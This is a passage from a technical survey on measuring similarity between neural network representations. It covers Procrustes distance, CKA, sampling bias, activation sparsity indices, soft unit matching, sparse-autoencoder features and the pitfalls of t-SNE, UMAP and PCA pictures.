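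Williams and colleagues checked how often this happens in real data. They compared 48 regions of the mouse brain, using responses to 1,600 frames of a film, and found violations for 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions using 1 minus the overlap, and for 14 pairs using RSA with Spearman correlation. Among 2,000 image classifiers of different designs, violations of the first kind affected about 10% of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs in the earliest layer. The effect on clustering was noticeable but limited, as the trees of brain regions built from the proper and improper distances were about 85% similar.

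Because the measure is a proper distance, Williams and colleagues could also represent each network as a point in Euclidean space. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the distances between brain regions were off by at most about 5%, and 95% of those between classifiers by at most about 10%. They could then use the coordinates in standard regression methods, for instance to predict a region's place in the anatomical hierarchy.

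We can also define a meaningful average of several models as the representation with the smallest total squared distance to all of them. To compute it, we rotate the models into a common frame and average their corresponding rows. If two models are each within 0.1 of that average, they are at most 0.2 apart by the triangle inequality. Averaging relies mainly on the rotation, and the triangle inequality only makes the resulting distances easier to interpret.

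The arccosine of linear CKA is also a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so none of this is a reason to prefer Procrustes to CKA.

### Size and width

Whether to normalise depends on whether the size of the activations matters. If Y is three times X, the normalised distance is 0, while the original distance is twice the norm of X. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) goes further and scales each row to length 1 before comparing models that turn scientific articles into vectors. In the four-point example, this would shrink (0, 2) to (0, 1) and (0, −2) to (0, −1), so X would match Y perfectly. Scaling the rows suits models whose users only look at the angles between vectors.

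A rotation requires two spaces of equal dimension, but layers often have different widths. One remedy is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which doesn't change the distances between inputs. Harvey and colleagues point out that the nuclear norm formula gives the same answer without the extra columns. The triangle inequality still holds.

The other remedy is to project both representations onto the same number of principal components, but the number chosen can change the result. In the previous section's example, keeping all 101 directions gives an overlap of 0.714, and keeping only the strongest one gives 1. Centring also makes the rows sum to zero, so k inputs or groups of inputs span at most k − 1 dimensions, which limits how many components can be kept. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) therefore treats the number of retained dimensions as a separate choice in the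 analysis rather than a preprocessing detail.

Copying every unit the same number of times has no effect on the score after normalisation, but extra units change it if they represent some features more than others. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) construct two networks that compute the same function from the same two uncorrelated features. One network has M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has the reverse. Their linear CKA is 2M/(M² + 1). Their Procrustes overlap is 2√M/(M + 1), which falls more slowly as M grows but also approaches 0. At M = 100, CKA is 0.02 and the overlap is 0.20, although a linear regression between the two networks would still fit perfectly.

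### Wide layers and few inputs

A rotation in D dimensions has D(D − 1)/2 free parameters. With many units and few inputs, the best rotation can therefore fit accidental patterns and make two networks look more similar than they are. Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 100 inputs and 10,000 units, have an overlap above 0.99, because random points in so many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. Their linear CKA is also about 0.99.

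Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, proved that the error in the squared distance per unit is at most proportional to D/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the width and N is the number of inputs. They also constructed a case where the error is proportional to √(D/N). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many inputs in the worst case. If the width doubles, keeping the error constant takes between two and four times as many inputs.

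They also tested the usual formula on recordings from mouse visual cortex. They took two groups of 40 neurons and paired the first group's responses to 400 images with the second group's responses to a different set of 400. The true similarity was therefore zero, but the formula still gave a clearly positive overlap. The same upward bias appeared for two ResNet-50 image classifiers when the sample was small, and the size of the bias depended on how the variance was spread over directions. Two pairs of networks can therefore get different scores on a small sample just because one pair has more evenly spread variance.

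Pospisil and colleagues propose an estimator that lets the user limit the bias by accepting more random error. For the mouse neurons, even with all 2,800 or so images, they could only narrow the similarity to between about 0.25 and 0.75. The problem is especially severe for convolutional layers. When Williams and colleagues treated every channel at every position as a separate unit, the estimated distance between two networks was still rising at 10,000 images. The estimate leveled off with fewer images when they rotated only the channels.

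### Does a high CKA guarantee a good rotation?

The previous section showed that CKA can be close to 1 while the Procrustes overlap is much lower. But Yamins and Nayebi prove that a high linear CKA implies a low Procrustes error once X has been rescaled. The rank of the representations explains how both statements can be correct.

Let K_X and K_Y be the centred tables of inner products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, divided by the number of inputs. Assume X is no wider than Y, and rescale X so that the two tables have the same Frobenius norm. Because CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables, the squared Frobenius norm of their difference is now 2‖K_Y‖²(1 − CKA). The nuclear norm of that difference is at most √r times its Frobenius norm, where r is the rank of the difference. Finally, a classical matrix inequality, the Powers–Størmer inequality, says that the squared Procrustes error is no greater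 than this nuclear norm. Together these steps give

$$\text{mean squared error}\ \le\ \sqrt{2r}\;\lVert K_Y\rVert_F\,\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}}$$

The rank r can be as large as the two widths added together. Dividing by the total variance of Y makes the bound easier to read:

$$\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of }Y}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{D_{\mathrm{eff}}}}$$

D_eff is the effective number of dimensions of Y, as defined in the previous section. If Y's variance is spread evenly over D units and X has the same width, then D_eff is D and r is at most 2D, so the width cancels and the bound is 2√(1 − CKA). A CKA of 0.99 then limits the error to 20% of the variance. If one direction carries nearly all of Y's variance, D_eff is about 1. For two layers of 512 units, r can then reach 1,024, and guaranteeing the same 20% limit requires a CKA of about 0.99998.

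The example with 101 directions is of this lopsided kind. There r is 101, D_eff is almost 1 and 1 − CKA is about 0.005, so the bound on the error is 100% of Y's variance. This bound is uninformative, since mapping every input to Y's mean would do as well. The actual error is also large, at about 97.5% of Y's variance with the scale used in the proof and 49% with the best scale. The two results would conflict only if CKA were much closer to 1, because the bound requires a CKA of about 0.99995 to guarantee an error below 10%.

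No proof can remove the dependence on dimension in general. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved an equivalent bound that starts from the difference between the two tables instead of from CKA, and gave an example that reaches it exactly. Yamins and Nayebi obtain a better rate, with an error proportional to 1 − CKA instead of its square root, if the rank stays fixed and the tables' nonzero eigenvalues stay well above zero. Representations with a long tail of weak directions do not meet that condition, so a CKA of 0.99 is a poor guide to how well a rotation would fit them, and computing the Procrustes distance directly is safer.

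### What a rotation can hide

Procrustes distance does not detect differences that a rotation or reflection removes, but such differences can affect what a network computes next. For example, if the four points of X are rotated by 45 degrees, the Procrustes distance between the original and rotated versions is 0. Suppose a ReLU then sets the negative activations to zero. In the original version, (−1, 0) and (0, −1) both become (0, 0), so every later layer gives the same output for those two inputs. In the rotated version, the four inputs become (0.71, 0.71), (0, 0.71), (0, 0) and (0.71, 0), which are all different.

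The Procrustes distance also doesn't show whether a feature belongs to a single unit or is spread over many, so it misses changes in sparsity. A stricter measure in the same family only allows the units to be reordered. In the four-point example, the best reordering gives an overlap of 0.32, compared with 0.949 for the best rotation, because one of the units has the opposite sign in Y. Computing both measures would show how much of an apparent match depends on mixing units.

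Any system that reads activations in fixed coordinates is also sensitive to rotation. Maystre and colleagues trained successive versions of a film recommender on ratings from different months. Each version represented films as vectors, and its training objective did not change if all the vectors were rotated together. They could not use one version's vectors to find similar films among another's until they applied the Procrustes rotation. A small distance therefore means that two models are interchangeable only after one model's vectors are rotated to match the other's.

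Yamins and Nayebi give conditions under which this blind spot would matter less. Suppose the activations of two ReLU networks, taken before the ReLU, match up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every unit in the earlier layer. Then the individual units of that layer must also match, apart from their order and scale, because a ReLU puts a bend in the network's function wherever its unit crosses zero, and no linear map can remove a bend. The exact theorem needs a perfect match at both layers, though a weaker version allows small errors. A low Procrustes distance at one layer is not enough. In transformers, the result applies to the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks but not to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer. The residual stream has no preferred axes in their analysis, so a measure that ignores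 rotation loses less information there.

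## What does activation sparsity add?

One layer may use a few strongly active units per input, while another spreads the same information over all its units. Activation sparsity measures this difference. By this measure, two representations are alike if they spread activity over their units to the same degree. Unlike CKA and Procrustes distance, activation sparsity can change when a representation is rotated.

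The comparison makes most sense when the individual axes have meaning. Klabunde and colleagues cite word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating such a space destroys the axes' meanings, so treating the rotated version as equivalent would be a mistake.

### Measuring the spread of activity

The simplest index is the share of entries in X that equal zero:

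$$\mathrm{zeros}(X)=\frac{\#\{(i,j):X_{ij}=0\}}{ND}$$

This index treats an activation of 0.001 like one of 1,000, so a little noise can change it completely. The Hoyer index avoids this problem by comparing the sum of a row's absolute values with the row's length. For a row x with D entries,

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(x)=\frac{\sqrt D-\sum_j|x_j|\,/\sqrt{\sum_jx_j^2}}{\sqrt D-1}$$

It is 1 if a single unit is active and 0 if all units are equally active. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, sorts the absolute values from smallest to largest, written |x|₍₁₎ to |x|₍D₎:

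$$\mathrm{Gini}(x)=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{|x|_{(k)}}{\sum_j|x_j|}\cdot\frac{D-k+\frac12}{D}$$

It is 0 if all units are equally active and 1 − 1/D if only one is.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checks fifteen sparsity indices against six requirements. For example, shifting activity from a strong unit to a weak one should lower sparsity, and multiplying every activation by the same number should not change it. Only the Gini index met all six. The Hoyer index failed the requirement that duplicating the whole vector should not change its sparsity. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a Hoyer index of 1, but two copies of it side by side have an index of 0.77. The Gini index is 0.75 for both, so it is the safer choice for comparing layers of different widths.

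Neuroscientists often use another index, which *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies to the units of a model:

$$S(r)=\frac{1-\frac1n\big(\sum_i|r_i|\big)^2/\sum_ir_i^2}{1-\frac1n}$$

The original formula has no absolute values because firing rates are never negative. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* uses absolute values because its recorded responses can have either sign, as many network activations can. S depends on the same ratio as the Hoyer index, so the two rank vectors with the same number of entries in the same order. Reporting both therefore adds little.

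If r is a row of X, S gives population sparseness, which is high when few units respond to that input. If r is a column, S gives lifetime sparseness, which is high when the unit responds to few inputs. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two are surprisingly poorly correlated for some codes. Suppose half of one layer's units respond equally to every input and the other half never respond, while each unit in a second layer responds to a random half of the inputs. Both layers have 50% zeros, but lifetime sparseness is 0 for the active units in the first layer and about 0.5 for the units in the second. It is undefined for the silent units because the formula divides by zero, so they need a separate count.

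*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains that a ReLU unit can become silent, producing zero for every input. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a ReLU language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a large fraction of the rows in the weight matrix before the ReLU had norms below a thousandth of the average. Silent units raise the overall count of zeros without showing that the layer responds selectively.

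### The same code on rotated axes

Let four inputs have a one-hot code, in which each input activates its own unit. Multiplying this code by a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, and dividing by 2 rotates it:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad XQ=Q=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Q is orthogonal, so the Procrustes distance between the two codes is 0 and their linear CKA is 1. But every sparsity index falls from the highest value possible for a layer with four active units to its minimum.

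| Index | One-hot code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 75% | 0% |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0 |
| Population sparseness S | 1 | 0 |
| Lifetime sparseness S | 1 | 0 |

The difference matters for anyone who works with single units. Suppose a linear classifier has one output for each input, and the correct output is 1 while the others are 0. If we ablate the second unit of the one-hot code by setting it to zero, the classifier fails to recognise only the second input. Ablating any one unit of the rotated code affects all four inputs, but the classifier still gets every input right because the correct output falls only to 0.75 and no wrong output rises above 0.25. An ablation study would therefore find a unit dedicated to each input only in the one-hot code.

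Single units also carry different information in the two codes. In the one-hot code, activity in the second unit identifies the second input. In the rotated code, the first unit has the same value for all inputs, and each of the others only divides the inputs into two pairs. The one-hot code is also easier to prune. For any one input, the next layer can skip the three inactive units without error, but skipping any unit of the rotated code changes the result.

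The rotation does not affect a linear readout whose weights can adapt to it. This also holds for a probe trained with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, because rotation preserves that sum. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, however, depends on the axes. For example, the weights that pick out the first input have absolute values that sum to 1 in the one-hot code and 2 in the rotated code.

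CKA and Procrustes require centred columns, but researchers need to compute sparsity before centring. In this example, centring gives both codes a Hoyer index of 0.27 and reverses which one has more zeros. The one-hot code then has no zeros, while 25% of the rotated code's values are zero because centring turns its constant first unit into zeros.

### When activations are never exactly zero

Many language models have no natural zeros to count. Their feed-forward blocks typically use SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. It multiplies two sets of activations entry by entry:

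$$h=\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x,\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU shrinks negative values towards zero, but it equals zero only at z = 0. A researcher therefore has to decide which small activations count as inactive. For brain recordings, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* used a threshold of four spikes. Network activations have no natural unit like the spike, so researchers usually set the threshold relative to the rest of the vector.

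*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares three such rules. Top-k keeps the k largest activations. Max-p keeps those that are at least a fraction p of the largest. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total. For the activations (6, 2, 1, 1), top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three and gives a sparsity of 25%. If the 6 were 600 and the others stayed the same, it would keep only one and give 75%. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that a few massive activations cause the unusually high sparsity they found in some layers.

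To choose p, they applied the same value to every layer, raised the sparsity step by step, and recorded the highest level at which a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine question-answering and language tasks. They call this level critical sparsity, and the table gives it for h in the Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
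| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% |

Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, but size was not the only factor. The pretrained Qwen2.5 models tolerated 71% sparsity at 3 billion parameters, 61% at 7 billion and 66% at 32 billion. The tolerated sparsity also varied considerably between tasks, so a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

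Critical sparsity is directly linked to behaviour, but it measures tolerance for deleting activations, while the Hoyer and Gini indices describe the activations as they are. Critical sparsity can also miss changes in behaviour other than accuracy. When Szatkowski and colleagues sparsified a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, its answers on a general-knowledge test tended to get longer, and its score fell partly because some answers exceeded the length limit.

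Other work fixes sparsity in advance. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) keeps k of n channels in each feed-forward block and defines sparsity as 1 − k/n. Because this value is a design choice, finding the same value in two models is not evidence that they are similar.

### Equal sparsity, different content

Sparsity indices describe each representation separately, so they cannot show whether two networks respond to the same things. Suppose two layers have two units each. In one layer, the first unit responds to inputs 1 and 2 and the second to inputs 3 and 4. In the other, the first unit responds to inputs 1 and 3 and the second to inputs 2 and 4. Both layers have 50% zeros, a Hoyer index of 1 for every input and the same lifetime sparseness for every unit. But their linear CKA and Procrustes overlap are both 0, because knowing which unit an input activates in one layer doesn't help predict which unit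 it activates in the other.

Something similar happens within a single language model, LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in a masked sequence over many steps. Szatkowski and colleagues measured its sparsity on programming problems and found that it stayed near 80% throughout. They also measured the overlap between the sets of units active at different steps, dividing the number active at both steps by the number active at either. Overlap with the first step fell rapidly, so the model used about the same number of units at each step but increasingly different ones.

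### Matching individual units

To compare content without ignoring the axes, we can look for units in the two networks that respond alike. The previous section described a version of Procrustes that only allows reordering, but it requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend it to different widths by letting a unit divide its match among several partners. If x_i and y_j are columns of X and Y, and D_X and D_Y are the widths, the distance is given by

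$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2$$

where the entries of P are nonnegative, each row of P sums to 1/D_X and each column to 1/D_Y. Every unit in X has the same amount of weight to distribute, and every unit in Y must receive the same amount. If the widths are equal, the best solution is a one-to-one matching, and d is the ordinary matching distance divided by √D. Soft matching also satisfies the triangle inequality.

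In the Hadamard example, the best matching gives an overlap of 0.5, compared with 1 for the best rotation. Each one-hot unit has only a partial match, because the unit it is paired with also responds to the other inputs.

Pairing every unit with its most similar partner, and allowing partners to be reused, would favour wide layers. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two networks of three units each, whose responses are uncorrelated, and a third network that contains copies of all six units. This method gives each small network a perfect score with the large one, even though the small networks score 0 with each other. The soft matching score, an average correlation between matched units, is 0.5 between each small network and the large one, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in that small network.

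Khosla and Williams used the soft matching score to test whether trained networks share axes as well as geometry. They took image classifiers trained from different random starts and gradually rotated the activations of one of them towards a random set of axes. This rotation would not change CKA or Procrustes. The soft matching score was highest on the original axes and fell steadily with rotation, in both early and late layers. They found the same pattern between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that the axes are not arbitrary in these convolutional networks, probably because ReLU acts on each unit separately. Most units may nonetheless lack close counterparts, since a score can be well above that of a random rotation and still be modest.

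Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images, but these results are harder to interpret. Linear regression ranked the models similarly in three visual pathways. Soft matching scored convolutional networks above transformers in the ventral pathway, which is associated with object recognition, and showed a better fit there than in the other two pathways. They count these results in soft matching's favour because they expected them. But each measurement in a brain scan pools many neurons, so the method matched the models' units to pooled activity rather than to individual neurons.

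### Sparsity, modularity and CKA

A sparse code may suggest that a network has separate parts for separate tasks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) studied this possibility in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to do five arithmetic tasks with pairs of seven-digit binary numbers, such as a + b and a(a + b). A penalty on the absolute values of the weights pushed the networks toward fewer connections, which makes the weights sparse but not necessarily the activations.

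To measure modularity, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn, or estimated the effect of doing so, and recorded how much each task's output changed. Their score is 0 if the important weights affect all tasks equally and 1 if each affects only one task. In the deepest of the three hidden-layer weight matrices, the median over 30 networks was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a penalty strength of 5. The first matrix remained much less specialised. Keeping only the weights important for one task preserved much of the accuracy on that task and reduced accuracy on the others, so the score reflected a difference in function.

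They also paired linear CKA with two other measures. The first was spectral entropy, which depends on the share λ_i of a layer's variance along each principal component:

$$H=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

Across 30 networks at each of seven sparsity strengths from 0 to 15, the median entropy fell from 3.279 to 2.280. With natural logarithms, this is a drop from about 27 equally strong directions to about 10. CKA between hidden layers and the output rose from 0.418 to 0.619, while CKA among the hidden layers stayed high. On its own, the rise in CKA would suggest that the hidden layers had become more like the output. The fall in entropy shows that the variance had also become concentrated in fewer directions, which may account for part of the rise because CKA gives strong directions so much weight.

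Shi and colleagues also measured the correlation between pairs of units, but for only four networks at each of four penalty strengths. Near-zero correlations became more common mainly in the first hidden layer under a weak penalty. Under stronger penalties, more pairs in the deeper layers had intermediate correlations. Units therefore did not become uniformly more independent as modularity increased.

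Neither spectral entropy nor unit correlations can replace a sparsity index. Spectral entropy ignores rotation, so it is the same for the one-hot code and its rotated version. Unit correlations depend on the axes, but in that example the sparser code has the more strongly correlated units, with correlations of −1/3 between the one-hot units and 0 between the rotated units that vary. In language models, Szatkowski and colleagues found that the gate activations and h had a similar effective rank, another measure of how widely variance is spread. But critical sparsity in the pretrained Gemma 3 27B was 53% for the gate activations and 74% for h.

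### Comparing learned features

The units of a language model's residual stream may have no special meaning, so researchers can instead compare the features that sparse autoencoders extract. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of 30 representations of captioned photographs, taken from text, image, multimodal and language models. They allowed 32 active features per input for text models, 64 for multimodal models and 128 for image models. This fixed the sparsity in advance, and they compared which inputs shared features.

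For samples of 1,000 inputs, Bangachev and colleagues measured neighbourhood overlap, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that are the same in both representations. With 10 neighbours, the overlap was usually higher for the sparse features than for the original activations, especially between models trained on different kinds of data. With 100 neighbours, it was consistently lower. They conclude that models agree mainly on which inputs are very similar, since 100 neighbours make up a tenth of the sample. The sparse code may also contribute to the lower overlap. Two inputs with no active features in common have a similarity of exactly 0, so the order of more distant neighbours may depend on a few incidental features.

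They also computed CKA on the sparse features but chose not to interpret it. The features are never negative and mostly zero, which gives all the representations a similar overall shape whatever their content.

To test individual features, Bangachev and colleagues found the one-to-one matching with the highest overall correlation between two models' features. They then shuffled one model's inputs and repeated the matching to see how well unrelated features match by chance. The real correlations were typically thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled ones. This rules out chance but does not show that the match is close, because the shuffled scores vary so little that even a small difference would be many standard deviations. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that sparse autoencoders do not recover a unique set of features, so a poor match may come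 from the autoencoders as well as from the models.

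## What can a two-dimensional picture of activations show?

A two-dimensional picture of activations can help a reader find the inputs that two networks treat differently, which a CKA score or a Procrustes distance does not identify. It shows each input as a dot, and the reader can colour the dots by class and look up individual inputs. Judged this way, two representations are alike if their pictures show the same clusters, gradients and outliers. For example, in both pictures, trucks may form a separate group, dogs may shade into cats, or a few photographs with blue backgrounds may lie far from everything else.

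No flat picture can preserve every relation between inputs. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance apart, as van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, but in a plane at most three can.

### What each method preserves

In the formulas below, x_i is the row of X for input i, and z_i is that input's position in the picture.

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the centred activations onto the two perpendicular directions with the most variance. If the columns of W are these directions, the picture is XW, and W minimises the reconstruction error

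$$\lVert X-XWW^{\top}\rVert_F^2,\qquad W^{\top}W=I$$

In a PCA picture, each coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of activations, which makes PCA the easiest method to interpret. But dots that overlap in the picture may be far apart along a third component. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues found this in a PCA picture of 3,450 human genotypes, where the first two components explained only 5.8% of the variance.

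Multidimensional scaling (MDS) preserves distances. Its metric version minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert\big)^2$$

Classical MDS, a simpler version, gives the same picture as PCA when the distances are Euclidean. In high-dimensional data, the distances between points tend to be similar, and a two-dimensional picture cannot reproduce that. When de Bodt and colleagues applied MDS to language-model vectors for 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, they got a fuzzy cloud with no useful structure.

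t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, preserves neighbours instead. It first converts distances into the probability that input i would pick input j as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2N}$$

The algorithm chooses each width σ_i so that every input has the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. t-SNE then moves the dots to minimise the mismatch between p and the corresponding similarities q in the picture:

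$$\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert z_k-z_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The method heavily penalises separating two neighbours, because p is large and q is small, but only slightly penalises placing two unrelated inputs close together. The numerator of q also falls slowly with distance. At a distance of 5 it is about 0.04, whereas the bell curve used in an earlier version of the method gives about 10⁻¹¹. Moderately different inputs can therefore lie far apart, so gaps can open between clusters.

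UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced, pulls neighbours together and pushes random pairs apart. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, write the loss that the software effectively minimises as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{neighbours}}\log\phi_{ij}\;-\;m\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\log(1-\phi_{ij}),\qquad \phi_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}$$

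In a perfect UMAP fit, the sum of 1/‖z_i − z_j‖² over all pairs of inputs would equal N(N − 1)/(2m), where N is the number of inputs and m is the number of random pairs per pair of neighbours. For 10,000 inputs and m = 5, that is about 10 million. The corresponding t-SNE sum, which uses 1/(1 + ‖z_i − z_j‖²), is typically only 0.5 to 1 million. UMAP's clusters look tighter because neighbours must move closer together to approach the larger total.

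*On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) showed that UMAP's optimisation ignores most information beyond which inputs are neighbours. Two layers in which inputs have the same neighbours can therefore produce much the same UMAP picture, even if the distances between inputs differ.

### Comparing two models fairly

A fair comparison uses the same inputs for both models, since the effect of a given perplexity depends on the number of points. It also uses the same preprocessing, perplexity or neighbour count, and software settings. PCA and MDS preserve overall scale, so both matrices should have Frobenius norm 1 unless the size of the activations matters to the comparison. Uniform scaling doesn't affect t-SNE, because the kernel width σ_i adapts to it. Both plots should use the same colours and the same scale on both axes.

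The next step is to plot each model's activations several times with different random seeds. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows five t-SNE runs on points along a trefoil knot, which is a closed loop. At perplexity 2, two runs gave a circle and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At perplexity 50, all five runs looked the same apart from rotations and reflections. If one model's plots differ between seeds as much as two models' plots differ from each other, the plots are not evidence that the models' representations differ.

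Positions in two separately fitted t-SNE plots cannot be compared. The loss depends only on distances between dots, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole picture does not change it. Also, p is almost zero between well-separated clusters, so the loss hardly constrains how they are arranged. Trucks may end up beside ships in one run and beside birds in another, even with identical activations. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting from the first two principal components, which makes the overall layout more faithful.

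Procrustes alignment solves the first problem. We centre the two N × 2 pictures, scale them to the same norm and rotate or reflect one to match the other, using the formula from the section on Procrustes. Alignment does not solve the second problem, because no rotation of the whole picture can swap two clusters, so we should compare the remaining mismatch with the mismatch between different seeds of the same model. Even then, the mismatch measures agreement between the pictures, which can differ from agreement between the representations.

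The alternative is a joint projection. The units of two networks do not correspond, so stacking X and Y directly would be meaningless. We first rotate X onto Y in the full space, then stack them into a matrix with 2N rows and fit a single PCA. Each input then appears as two dots on the same axes, and the line between them shows how far apart its two representations are in that plane. The inputs with the longest lines are worth examining first.

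Joint pictures made with UMAP need more caution. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared two methods for merging measurements of cells from different experiments. In the original space, the methods mixed the two sets of cells about equally. In the UMAP pictures, one method appeared to mix them well and the other hardly at all.

### False sizes, gaps and clusters

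Wattenberg and colleagues drew samples from known distributions to see which features of a t-SNE plot are reliable. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size, because t-SNE adapts σ_i to local density. They also plotted three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. Perplexity 50 showed the spacing well, but lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing correctly. When they plotted 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions at perplexity 2, the plot seemed to contain distinct clusters.

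A two-dimensional picture can also misrepresent gradients. De Bodt and colleagues note that in the genotype data, t-SNE and UMAP may place a child of parents from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two. PCA showed a more continuous structure.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) traces some of these problems to the formula for p. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ_i²), so p does not change. For example, if two clusters have squared distances of 1 within each cluster and 4 between them, adding 1,000 to every squared distance leaves p the same. The silhouette score in the table is a point's average distance to the other cluster minus its average distance to its own, divided by the larger of the two.

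| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 31.64 |
| Distance between clusters | 2 | 31.69 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| Possible t-SNE pictures | The same | The same |

With 100 points in each cluster, the linear CKA between the original and shifted data is only 0.14, and the Procrustes overlap is 0.69. Two datasets can therefore have identical t-SNE pictures and a low similarity score. Bergam and colleagues also started from real measurements of 2,638 cells and constructed a dataset with almost no separation between clusters. Its t-SNE picture was nearly indistinguishable from the original's.

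Nearly identical data can also produce different pictures. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got strikingly different t-SNE pictures depending on the changes. They proved that any picture t-SNE can produce can also come from almost equidistant points. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

t-SNE can also hide outliers. However remote an input is, its values of p add up to at least 1/(2N), so t-SNE has to place it fairly close to some of the others. For large datasets, the gap between one dot and the rest cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, or 3.3 units if they are less than one unit wide. In practice, Bergam and colleagues seldom saw a gap of more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the others, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent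 ones apart. PCA is therefore a better way to look for the few extreme images that Nguyen and colleagues found to be responsible for the blocks in CKA maps.

### Are the pictures arbitrary?

Chari and Pachter argue that such pictures are counterproductive even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space with its 30 nearest in t-SNE and UMAP pictures. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in at least one set, was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. They also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant, and its pictures preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

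Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but objected that both measures concerned only distances. They measured what share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the picture were also among its ten nearest in the original space. This share was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP in all three datasets and below 5% for PCA and the elephant. Predicting a cell's type from its neighbours in the picture was over 90% accurate with t-SNE and UMAP and under 62% with the other two. The cell types came from clustering, which could have biased this test, but simulated cells of known types gave the same result.

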